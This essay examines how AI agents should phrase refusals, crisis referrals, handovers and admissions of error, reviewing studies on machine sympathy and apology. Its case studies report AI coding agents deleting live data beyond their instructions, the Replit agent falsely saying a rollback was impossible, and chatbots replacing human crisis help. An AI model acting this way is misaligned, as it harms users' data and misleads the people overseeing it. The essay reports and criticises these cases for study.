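Their own sample wording seems to justify that concern. The AI doesn't mention a helpline until it has acknowledged the person's feelings and asked how they feel about the safety rule, and someone in immediate danger may leave before then. The person can't tell from "Some of my safety rules might limit this topic" what the AI will no longer do. The last step invites them to come back to the AI. A developer could keep the short sentence about whose limits these are and put the referral much earlier.

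### Do people contact the service?

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked 53 US adults about a time they had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One person grew frustrated with the repeated advice and went to sleep. But 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew, so people who ignored the helpline did not necessarily avoid human help.

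The survey can't show that the chatbots prompted those steps, because it had no comparison group. The respondents found the survey through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and most were satisfied with the AI. Over half had never tried a helpline, and only four described themselves as actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot.

Referrals from people also often fail. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes a study of a US lifeline in which 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers who received a referral went on to use mental health care. Those callers had already called for help, so they were probably more willing to accept it than someone talking to a chatbot.

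Two randomised trials tested whether a few extra sentences could get more people to use the help they were offered. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, studied 1,580 users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts suggested a crisis. The trial ran in 2017, before chatbots based on large language models. All the users saw a list of crisis services. The app then asked half of the users how likely they were to use one. If they said they were unlikely to, it invited them to say what was stopping them, and answered common worries with a short, sympathetic explanation, for example that calls lead to emergency visits in under 1% of cases.

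In a follow-up hours later, 48.9% of respondents in this group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the other respondents. Only 41% of participants answered. If none of the people who didn't answer had used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. The question itself may also have contributed to the difference, since only one group had to think about whether they would use the services.

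Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, adapted the idea for the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. People with severe suicidal thoughts gave their reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read general advice, while the others read a friendly, informal message about their reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help.

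| Outcome among the 772 people who finished | General advice | Friendly, tailored message |
|---|---|---|
| Used the direct link to the helpline | 35.7% | 33.1% |
| Said they were likely to contact it later | – | Slightly higher |
| Satisfaction | – | Slightly higher |

The friendly message improved people's stated intentions and their feelings about the website, but not their observed behavior. Some may have called later, but the helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't trace those calls. A developer who measured only intentions would have called the message a success. Both trials changed information as well as tone, so neither isolates the effect of warmth.

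The Dutch trial also provides weak evidence that an easy route to help matters. Everyone finished on a page with two buttons, one to exit and one to reach the helpline. About a third chose the helpline, even though the trial had excluded people who were already very likely to contact it. In ordinary use, fewer than 10% of people who take the website's self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. But the trial's participants were volunteers who had stayed to the end, and pressing a button is not the same as talking to a counsellor. Neither trial compared a direct connection with a phone number, so developers can't yet tell how much a direct connection adds.

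Some systems can now contact a human directly. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained staff review the case before any alert goes out, and the alert contains no transcript. The distressed person doesn't have to make a call, but the feature only helps people who have someone to nominate and who set it up beforehand. The announcement gives no figures on how often contacts got in touch or users got help.

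OpenAI's other published results measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not whether more people get help. The company estimated that, with its October 2025 update, 65% fewer replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards. In difficult conversations on these subjects, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, though pairs of clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about what counted as undesirable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a further 50% improvement in safe replies in long test conversations where the risk of suicide or self-harm became clear only gradually.

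### When the AI becomes the support

Among Koko users who were unlikely to use a crisis service, the most common reason was "I just want to chat", which 53% selected. A warm AI offers that at any hour and without judgement. This may keep someone safe through a bad night, but it may also let them put off talking to a person who could do more.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,550 scripted conversations run with 17 models in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined each referral up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services since January 2026. In this test, every model recommended outside help, almost always in its first reply, but they behaved very differently after the first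 "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you".

| Model | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way of getting help | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

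The first three columns give shares of replies while the user was declining help, and the last gives shares of conversations. Models that stopped referring the user to human help sooner presented themselves as the user's support more often (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 models). For example, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers in one conversation and then, when the user declined, replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a model, the newer one stopped making referrals sooner.

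This only partly supports the worry about warmth. The study had no human participants, so it can't show that anyone would have delayed getting help. Its main measure may also be unfair to an AI that stops to listen. The script changed the subject after the first reply without a referral, so a model that would have raised the helpline again two messages later counted as having dropped it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped referring after one refusal, yet it returned to the referral in three quarters of conversations. Repeating a helpline number ten times may only annoy the user, as it did in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues.

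Only 2% of the models' replies that urged outside help asked why the person didn't want it, although the Koko trial suggests that asking about the reason and responding to it can raise uptake. Warmth is useful here because a person is more likely to explain a fear of the police to someone who doesn't seem to be judging them.

To the customer who can't see how to go on, the shop's agent could write: "I'm sorry things are this hard. Are you thinking about suicide? I'm a shop's assistant and can't give you the help you need, but I can connect you to a crisis counsellor now, by phone or text. Is anything making that difficult?" Nobody has tested this wording, but it is kind, makes the agent's limits clear, and prioritises connecting the customer to a counsellor over further conversation. The shop would have to set up that connection first and check any details the agent gives, since training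 for warmth can make models less accurate with sad users.

### Ordinary handovers

Most escalations don't involve a crisis. A customer may want a manager, or the agent may find a payment problem it can't fix. "I'm passing you to someone who can help" is friendly, but it misleads a customer who will wait two days for an email. A better message would be: "Our returns team will email you by Thursday. I've sent them your receipt and this conversation, so you won't need to explain the problem again."

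Sympathy can delay these handovers too. A shop saves staff time when its AI agent keeps a customer talking, so it has a reason to have the agent offer more sympathy instead of transferring the customer to a person. Angry customers, who were less satisfied with humanlike chatbots in earlier research, may most need a quick transfer.

An easy transfer can also mislead. If the refund decision is final, handing the customer to a colleague suggests that the colleague might reverse it. Before the transfer, the agent should say what the colleague can and cannot change.

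## How should an AI agent admit a mistake?

Suppose the shop's developer asks a coding agent to empty the order table in a test database. The agent is connected to the live database instead, so it deletes 12,000 real orders. It could report this in two ways.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Mostly regret | "I'm so sorry. I've made a terrible mistake and deleted some of your data. You trusted me, and I let you down. I know how stressful this must be. I take full responsibility, and I promise it will never happen again." |
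| Mostly facts and repair | "I deleted all 12,000 orders from the live database at 14:32. You asked me to empty the test database, and I didn't check which one I was connected to. Staff can't look up orders or issue refunds until the data is back. I've stopped making changes. There is a backup from 14:00, which I haven't tested and which won't include later orders. Shall I restore it to a separate copy for you to check? I can still delete live data, so please remove that permission first. I'm sorry." |

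An error admission can have six parts, and the two messages treat each of them differently.

| Part | Mostly regret | Mostly facts and repair |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "Some of your data" | Which data, how much and when |
| Who is responsible | The agent, in general terms | The agent, which skipped a particular check |
| Effects | The developer's stress | Staff can't look up orders or issue refunds |
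| Regret | Most of the message | Two words |
| Repair | None | A backup, its limits and a next step |
| Preventing a repeat | A promise | Removing a permission |

The first message expresses more care, but the developer can't act on it without asking which data is gone. The second would be just as useful with a sentence about the developer's stress, but the facts should come first because the damage may still be spreading. Admitting the mistake quickly probably also helps with trust. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people building LEGO cars with an AI assistant's guidance trusted it more when it told them about its mistakes, and telling them early tended to work better.

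Most of the six parts also appear in the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, which Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Who's Sorry Now*. Smith's features include a detailed record of the facts, acceptance of blame by someone with the standing to accept it, a commitment to reform, and suitable emotions. The last raises the question of whether a machine's regret can be sincere. Standing is also a problem, because the coding agent can say which of its steps caused the loss but can't compensate anyone, and a person gave it access to the live database.

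An agent may also lack the authority to fix its mistake. If the refund agent told a customer that the limit was 60 days, it can admit that the limit is 30, but the shop has to decide whether to honour the 60-day limit. The agent should say who will decide and when.

### What patients want to hear after a medical error

Injured patients ask for much the same things. Gallagher and colleagues (2003) held 13 focus groups with patients and doctors for *Patients' and Physicians' Attitudes Regarding the Disclosure of Medical Errors*. Patients wanted an apology, and they wanted to know what had happened, why, what the doctors would do about the consequences, and how they would prevent it from happening again. Doctors agreed in principle that they should disclose harmful errors, but they often described the harm without saying that an error had caused it. Many worried that an apology would expose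 them to a lawsuit.

Evidence on lawsuits is mixed. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began disclosing errors and offering compensation when they were at fault, new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters (Kachalia et al., 2010). But claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, and the hospitals offered money as well as disclosure, so an apology alone might not have had the same effect.

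Many US states have tried to encourage doctors to apologize by stopping patients from using apologies as evidence in court. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found that these laws did not reduce lawsuits, and made them more likely for doctors who don't regularly perform surgery. One possible reason is that an apology alerts patients to errors they would have missed. A shop whose agent admits its mistakes could get more complaints for the same reason, so this is another reason not to judge the agent by the number of complaints.

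### Which apologies do chatbot users prefer?

Ashktorab and colleagues compared three kinds of apology in a preregistered study, publishing their plan before collecting the data. The 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user called Alice noticed it, then chose between two apologies, each followed by the same successful correction. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry." An explanatory one added a cause, and an empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described how the mistake might have affected Alice.

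| The chatbot's mistake | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| It gave the wrong time for a reservation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| It suggested nursing or teaching to a girl who liked problem solving | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat both of the others |
| It invented a research paper | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall. About half the time they chose one, they said they valued the explanation. When they rejected one, the most common complaints were that it contained unnecessary information (19%) or made excuses (12%). The complaint about excuses helps explain the exception, the biased career advice, where the chatbot blamed stereotypes in its training data and some participants thought it was shifting the blame.

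The explanation for the invented paper was true but not very informative. The chatbot said that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, which would apply equally to its correct answers. This may be why the explanation did not clearly work better than a bare "I'm sorry." Similarly, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that, in research on robots, LeMasurier and colleagues found that specific explanations of a failure increased trust more than generic ones.

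The empathic apologies also contained some information. "I realize this mix-up might have caused some confusion and inconvenience" expresses concern and names an effect of the mistake. The study therefore compared different parts of an error admission, and didn't test the effect of adding regret to a complete set of facts. It also measured which message people liked after a harmless mistake that the chatbot had already fixed. The developer with 12,000 missing orders might be less patient with all three messages.

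Preferences also varied between participants. People who enjoyed chatting with AI were more likely to choose empathic apologies, while those who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour were more likely to choose explanatory ones. Participants who thought chatbots had less agency also tended to choose empathic apologies.

### Who should take the blame?

Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022), in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, had 37 people shop with five simulated voice assistants, each of which confused two words that sound alike, such as a hair bow and an archery bow. After correcting the mistake, four assistants apologised, either seriously or jokingly, and blamed either themselves or their engineers. The fifth only said "Let's try that again."

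Participants most liked the assistant that apologised seriously and took the blame (4.26 out of 5, against 3.81 for no apology). But they did not rate it clearly higher than the assistant that never apologised on intelligence, satisfaction or willingness to use it again. They were less willing to use the assistant that apologised seriously but blamed the engineers than the one that never apologised (3.24 against 3.81). With 37 mostly young participants, the study could easily have missed smaller benefits of a good apology.

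In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, Kim and Song (2021) had 193 participants make 40 investment choices with advice from an AI. After the advice failed, a humanlike agent regained more trust by blaming itself, while a machine-like one regained more by blaming outside causes. Mahmood and colleagues suggest this may be because people see a machine's competence as fixed. If so, a machine that admits a fault in itself would give them reason to expect the same fault again.

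This tempts developers to choose whichever cause restores the most trust. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarises an experiment in which blaming an outside cause also worked better for an AI on an objective task, estimating weights. According to the summary, the researchers thought it might sometimes be acceptable for an AI to blame an outside cause falsely, for example to keep people calm while they use a navigation aid. A calm driver may well be safer, but a developer who believes that a faulty backup service deleted the orders will repair that service and leave the agent's access alone. An agent that admits an error therefore has to give the real cause or say that it doesn't know.

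A message that damages trust or fails to repair it can still lead people to rely on a machine more sensibly. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay in which blaming the user was a poor way to restore trust but reduced inappropriate compliance with the machine. This result doesn't mean that agents should insult their users.

### Trust can return before the repair does

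Expressing regret can restore trust on its own, which is helpful if the agent has fixed the problem but dangerous if it hasn't. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), an agent let its human partner down and then offered an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, and it recovered more when the agent also explained itself.

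*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) shows how much a message can change trust when the AI's performance stays the same. The study asked 300 people to judge an AI's identifications of shapes or animals, some familiar and some obscure. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten rounds, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Just before the last ten, most participants saw one of four messages: an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, or an announcement that the model had been updated. The rest saw no message.

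Announcing a model update worked best, leaving trust about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than no message did, and higher than it was before the mistakes began. But the researchers had simulated the AI and fixed its accuracy in advance, so there was no model to update. An apology came second, but it was clearly better than only one other response, a denial.

Accuracy improved in this experiment, so some of the returning trust was justified. Trust had recovered only partly without any message, and a truthful report of a real repair could help people go back to a tool that now works. A false report, though, would presumably have the same effect at first. Participants could notice if the AI called a rectangle a circle, but they couldn't check its names for obscure animals. Developers similarly can't check an agent's claim to have fixed something they don't understand.

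An apology can do harm if it restores people's trust in the agent and they stop checking its commands. Suppose that one in every 200 of the coding agent's delete commands would hit the wrong data, and that a developer who reads each command first catches nine in ten of those. Over 1,000 commands, reading them cuts the expected number of accidents from 5 to 0.5. If a moving apology persuades the developer to stop reading, the expected number returns to 5, even though the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

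Few recent experiments have measured whether people rely on an AI again after it apologises. OwnYourAI summarises one that did, which recorded how far people moved their own estimates towards the AI's advice. A simple apology did not significantly restore reliance, and people were less forgiving of the AI than of a human expert. This evidence is tentative because it comes from a commercial summary and not the study itself, but it suggests that a plain "sorry" may affect people's behaviour less than their ratings of the AI.

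In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), a friendly chatbot told 120 people something false about food or sleep, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, the chatbot itself, an expert chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. All three were about equally effective at correcting people's beliefs, but people rated the chatbot as more trustworthy when it had corrected itself (5.59 out of 7, against about 4.8 in the other two groups). One participant said the correction had reinforced their trust in the chatbot's accuracy, though it was much better evidence that the chatbot could correct an error than that its next claim would be right.

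### What the Replit agent got wrong

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. The agent deleted a live company database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Tom's Hardware recounts that Lemkin discovered the loss and asked the agent about it. The agent expressed deep remorse in its answers, but some of them were false.

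| Part | What the agent told Lemkin | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | It had wiped the database | Correct |
| Who is responsible | It had violated his "explicit trust and instructions" | Correct, but incomplete |
| Why | It had "panicked" | Nobody could check this |
| Effects and repair | It had destroyed every version, and a rollback was impossible | Wrong |

The last mistake could have done the most harm. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work after all. As the software engineer Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, Lemkin got the data back only because he went against the agent's advice. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, at least in the development environment. The agent could have looked this up or said it didn't know.

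Its explanation was not much more useful. "Panicked" describes a human state of mind and gives an engineer nothing to change. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, named a more practical cause: an agent working in development could delete production data, the data a live service uses. All the repair and prevention came from the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by separating development and production databases automatically, improving its rollback system and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad also offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025).

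The agent may also have been agreeing with Lemkin, who asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. A sycophantic model could easily accept an accusation and add to it. The accusation was right in this case, but developers should still check a confession against the system's logs, since a model could be as wrong about what it did as this one was about the rollback.

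### A plainer admission in 2026

In July 2026, Antipov reported a similar accident in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 confused a live system with a test one. This time, backups saved only part of the data. An agent can therefore be as wrong to assume that all the data is recoverable as to assume that none of it is.

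A case from September 2026 shows a better opening. A developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a test copy of a project without touching the original. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. The agent followed them while clearing out the copy and deleted 48,218 files it should have kept. It then told the developer to stop and read its message, and wrote, "I broke something."

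Those few words come in the right order. Stopping matters because further work on a computer can overwrite deleted files that might still be recoverable. The agent also reported the damage when it finished the task, whereas Lemkin had to discover his loss himself. The case rests on the developer's own account in a since-deleted Reddit post, as TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* notes. We also can't tell from the wording alone how accurate the rest of the agent's report was.

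Plain speech did not make the agent safe either. It had done the first ten of the developer's eleven tasks well, so the developer had no warning about the pointers. An agent also should not rush to make amends. *Oops, I Did It Again* cites research in which people trusted a robot more when it attempted even an imperfect repair than when it did nothing. But with deleted files, an imperfect repair could destroy what is left, so the agent should propose the repair and wait.

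### Promises a model can't keep

"It will never happen again" is the riskiest sentence in the mostly regretful message. A person would probably remember making a terrible mistake, but a language model does not normally learn from a conversation in this way, because its parameters stay the same until someone retrains it. Unless the agent or its developer saves a note, the next session may start with no record of the accident or the promise.

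An apology is also a poor predictor of what a model will do. *From Apology to Action* (2026) compared AI agents' apologies in strategic games with the compensation they paid and their next moves. The pattern across the three differed greatly between models, and no single measure captured it.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews research on robots in which trust fell more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts at repair. Other messages also become less effective when mistakes are repeated. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports an experiment with 240 people in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trust in a robot that had made three mistakes. It is appropriate for people to lose trust in a robot that keeps failing.

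An agent can make a change that the user can inspect instead of promising to do better. "I'll be more careful" gives the developer nothing to check. "I've added a note to the project instructions telling me to confirm which database I'm using" is better because the note will survive the conversation, but the agent could still ignore it, as Replit's agent ignored the freeze. A permission setting that prevents the agent from deleting live data doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour. If only the developer can change that setting, the agent should say so and warn that the same thing could happen again until it's changed.

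## Is it honest for a machine to say that it is sorry?

The coding agent that deleted 12,000 orders ended its better report with "I'm sorry", and the refund agent opened its warm message with the same words. Nobody knows whether current AI models feel anything. A model's own statements are poor evidence, because it learned to write about feelings from people who have them. But "I'm sorry" can do more than report a feeling, and some of its other uses are easier to defend when the speaker is a machine.

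| What "I'm sorry" can do | A plainer version | What would make it true | Can an AI say it truthfully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a feeling | "I feel terrible about this" | The agent feels bad | Nobody can tell |
| Acknowledge a loss | "This is a serious setback" | The loss is as serious as the agent says | Yes, if it has the facts right |
| Accept responsibility | "The error was mine" | The agent caused the harm and can answer for it | Only the part about the cause |

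An agent that says "I feel terrible about this" has no good grounds for the claim. It may not be lying, since a liar believes that what they say is false, but honest speakers don't assert things they can't know. Saying "I have no feelings about this" would have the same problem. It is much safer to say "This is a serious setback, and the error was mine", because the developer can check the setback against the missing orders and the error against the logs.

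According to *AI Apology*, a valid admission of responsibility requires both causing the harm and being accountable for it. The coding agent caused the harm but is not accountable for it, so "the error was mine" is accurate about the cause, but "I take full responsibility" would be an overstatement.

When the refund agent correctly denies a late claim, it has no error to admit, so its "I'm sorry" can only report a feeling or acknowledge a loss. The customer can tell which from the next few words, such as "I know you hoped for your money back" for a loss or "This breaks my heart" for a feeling.

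### The case that it deceives

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) make the most detailed case against machine apologies. They argue that an apology, like an umpire's call, is an act and not just a statement. To apologize, a speaker must take personal responsibility for the wrong and be able to commit to behaving differently. They think chatbots can do neither, so even an elaborate apology from one is worth no more than a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold.

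Magnus and colleagues also consider whether users could knowingly pretend that a chatbot's apology is real. People may already pretend that someone has asserted a chatbot's factual statements, which is useful because they learn about the world. By pretending that an apology is real, they would learn only about an imaginary speaker. But Magnus and colleagues allow that if a chatbot apologised more for worse mistakes, and refused to apologise when it had made none, users could learn from its apologies how bad the situation was.

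The chatbots they describe don't meet that standard, because they tend to apologise whenever a user complains. In one test, a user told Microsoft Copilot that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost them $130. The user hadn't yet said what the answer was about, but Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and that the user's trust was important to it. The apology could pass as acknowledging a loss, but by saying that the user's trust was important to it, Copilot claimed to care, which the user can't check.

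This complaint about indiscriminate apologies is the most convincing part of the argument because it holds whatever a chatbot turns out to be. Other parts are weaker. Magnus and colleagues hold that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, but they cite philosophers who think language models may have something like beliefs. They also point out that many chatbots forget earlier conversations, which is a limit of particular products. And a sentence such as "The error was mine" can be true, and mislead no one, even if it does less than a person's apology would.

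*Simulated empathy is a trap that we cannot see*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, puts the objection more emotionally, describing "a particular kind of cruelty in making promises that cannot be kept". Its examples include a Belgian father who confided his fears about the climate to a chatbot for six weeks. That kind of dependence is a serious worry for companion apps and for agents that talk to people in distress, but much less of one when a customer reads a single kind sentence about headphones.

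### Is sympathy ever meant literally?

Defenders of machine sympathy can reply that polite formulas aren't literal claims. Someone who begins a letter "Dear Sir" isn't claiming to feel affection, and Magnus and colleagues themselves accept that rote apologies may have some value as rituals of politeness. This is a good defence of a brief "I'm sorry" at the start of a denial, but a weaker one of sympathy written for the occasion, which reads as if someone had thought about the customer's situation and been moved by it.

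Some evidence suggests that people make allowances for machines. *Why Consumers Prefer Chatbots' Simulated Empathy* (2026) reports four experiments in which 1,435 people imagined sharing good or bad events with a chatbot or a human. They liked false empathy better from the chatbot than from the human because they expected chatbots to feel less. People who don't expect a chatbot to have feelings are hard to deceive about them. But the events were imaginary, and someone in real trouble may think less clearly about what a chatbot can feel.

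Human professionals also express sympathy by routine. The SPIKES protocol gives doctors phrases to use, and a doctor who says "I wish the news were better" for the fifth time that day may not feel much. Few patients would call this dishonest, so honesty doesn't seem to require a feeling at that moment. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because patients are usually right to assume that their doctor wants them to do well, and nobody knows whether an AI wants the same for its users. Doctors also offer a plan for care along with their sympathy. An agent does something similar when it offers to fill in the warranty claim, but not when it only sympathises.

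Another defence of machine sympathy is based on its effect on the recipient. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes the view of some researchers that whether empathy is "real" matters less than whether the recipient feels comforted and understood. An AI doesn't tire of listening and is available to people who have nobody else. This is a good reason to think that machine sympathy can help people, but it doesn't show that the sympathy is honest, since being misled can also make a person feel cared for.

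Finally, removing all warmth can also give a false impression. People treat unkind behaviour as more revealing than kind behaviour, so a customer might take a bare "We will not refund your headphones" to mean that the shop suspects a false claim or doesn't care. This is a reason to acknowledge the loss, which corrects the false impression with a true statement. It doesn't justify saying "I feel terrible", because the agent can show that the loss matters without claiming a feeling.

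### When people know it comes from a machine

The honesty of machine sympathy would hardly matter if people gave that sympathy no weight. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives. Each person later received a reply from either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers told them, sometimes falsely, that the reply came from a human or from an AI. In all, 456 people rated the replies. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course on statistical analysis, reanalysed the data and gives these averages.

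| | How heard people felt (1–7) | How connected they felt to the responder (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the reply | 5.74 | 4.71 |
| A person wrote the reply | 5.17 | 4.07 |
| The label said AI | 5.13 | 3.94 |
| The label said human | 5.81 | 4.88 |

AI-written replies made people feel 0.57 points more heard, and labeling a reply as AI-written made them feel 0.68 points less heard. Wakslak told USC Marshall School of Business that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out". When the labels were truthful, people felt about equally heard by the AI and by the other participants, who had no training in giving support.

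The label lowered people's sense of connection by 0.94 points but their ratings of the reply's accuracy by only 0.32. They seem to have doubted the source more than the reply. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) similarly argues that disclosure changes how people judge the source, not the response.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote every response and only the stated source changed. People found the responses more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. They also rated supposedly human responses lower if they suspected that an AI had helped. The effect came mainly from responses that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Knowing that a machine wrote the message may therefore weaken "I feel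 terrible about this" more than "This is a serious setback", which is also the more honest wording, though the researchers did not compare sentences like these.

In the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants repeatedly picked a response from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were true. They picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's responses higher. The difference was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants had written the human responses, but only about 0.2 when the human responses came from trained crisis responders or had been chosen for their quality. So people can value sympathy that they know comes from a machine, but much of the AI's advantage may come from comparing it with ordinary writers.

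Some recent results are less favourable. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than humans did only when people thought it was human. Individuals also react differently to chatbots. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), one participant said that "the fact that it was a chatbot made it annoying", while another could tell it was a bot but felt it was trying to be understanding.

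### Sympathy from the machine that said no

In most of these experiments, people received sympathy for problems the speaker had not caused. A customer whose refund the agent has just denied may be less receptive to it.

*The rise of chatbots* (Yu, Xiong and Shen, 2022) reports six studies of rejected service requests. Customers judged the service less harshly when a chatbot turned them down than when a human did, because they hadn't expected a chatbot to be flexible. This advantage disappeared when the agent apologised with emotion. The emotion may have made the chatbot seem more flexible, so that customers resented its refusal more. Or it may have made the human more likeable, so that customers judged the human's refusal less harshly. Only the first explanation would be a reason for a chatbot to avoid emotional apologies.

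Chatbots may not have this advantage at all. Digital Journal's *How does AI make us feel about ourselves?* describes research led by Gizem Yalcin Williams at the University of Texas at Austin, in which people felt the same about bad news whether a human or an AI delivered it. The results may differ because feelings about the news are distinct from judgements of the service.

In *When customers know it's AI*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied replies to complaints about food deliveries. Participants rated each reply before and after learning whether a person or an AI had written it. They thought the AI was competent at routine problems but saw its sympathy as inauthentic when the complaint was emotional, especially after they learned the source. Part of that reaction may have been annoyance at finding out late, which an agent can avoid by saying at the start that it is an AI.

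People who knew generative AI better were more critical, so the problem may not fade as customers get used to these systems. Yin and colleagues found a smaller label penalty among people who felt positively about AI, but people who know AI well don't necessarily like it.

In the University of South Florida experiments, customers disliked chatbots that mirrored their frustration. The researchers explain this as reactance, a negative response people have when they feel that someone has threatened their control or crossed a boundary. Customers objected to a machine recognising and responding to their emotions, and they thought it less competent as a result. An agent can acknowledge a loss without telling customers what they feel. Instead of "You must be very frustrated", it can say "Seven weeks is a short life for a pair of headphones". That may be less intrusive, and it describes what happened,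 which the agent knows to be true.

### Who is sorry when a company says no?

The refund agent is applying a 30-day limit that the shop set. Companies have long written "we regret to inform you", and nobody supposes that a company feels sad. An institution can still regret a decision in a practical sense, by recognising the harm to the customer and acting on it, such as by making an exception or reviewing the rule. If the shop does none of this, it is only being polite when it expresses regret.

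Sympathy from an agent can also hide who made the choice. "I wish I could give you a different answer" suggests that nobody in the conversation can change the outcome, and it makes the agent look like a fellow victim of the rule. The agent may be powerless, but the shop that operates it wrote the rule and could change it at any time.

Yu and colleagues' results show what a company could gain from this. Customers forgave the chatbot because they didn't expect it to be flexible, but the company decides how flexible its chatbot can be. A shop could forbid its agent to make exceptions and then get less blame for the refusals. UTS's *How can marketers deliver better customer experiences in 2026?* already advises marketers, "Bad news? Use AI", with a price increase as its example. The advice draws on experiments by Garvey and colleagues, one of whom works at the university's business school. The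 researchers had ethical doubts about this use of AI and hoped that publicising the effect would help consumers make better decisions.

Even an honest admission of error can protect the company. If the coding agent says only "the error was mine", the developer may not ask who gave it permission to delete live data. A complete account would include both the agent's error and the permission, and the person who granted the permission should apologize for it.

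When denying a request, the agent can say whose decision it is and still be kind: "The shop has a 30-day limit and has decided not to make an exception. I know that leaves you without working headphones. If you think the limit is unfair, I can pass that on to the returns manager, though it won't change this decision." The agent should offer to pass on the complaint only if the manager will read it.

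## How would one test whether warmth helps?

A study that settled the question would compare the same AI refusal with and without sympathy, and record what people understood and did. It could have three stages. An online experiment would vary the tone and keep the facts the same. An automated audit would check whether real models keep the facts when a developer tells them to be kind. A field trial would follow real customers for several weeks.

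### Four versions of one refusal

The online experiment independently varies whether the agent is warm or plain and whether it states the refusal or leaves readers to infer it. In the coding scheme of Li and colleagues, a stated refusal contains a phrase that directly negates the requested action.

A fair implied refusal gives readers enough facts to work out the answer. The shop's vague messages are unsuitable because they don't contain a decision, so no reader could pass a test on what was decided.

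| Part of the message | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Plain: "This message is about the headphones you bought from us. It answers the refund request that you sent to our returns team today." | Warm: "I'm sorry your headphones have failed. Seven weeks is a short life for a pair, and it's a nuisance to be without them." |
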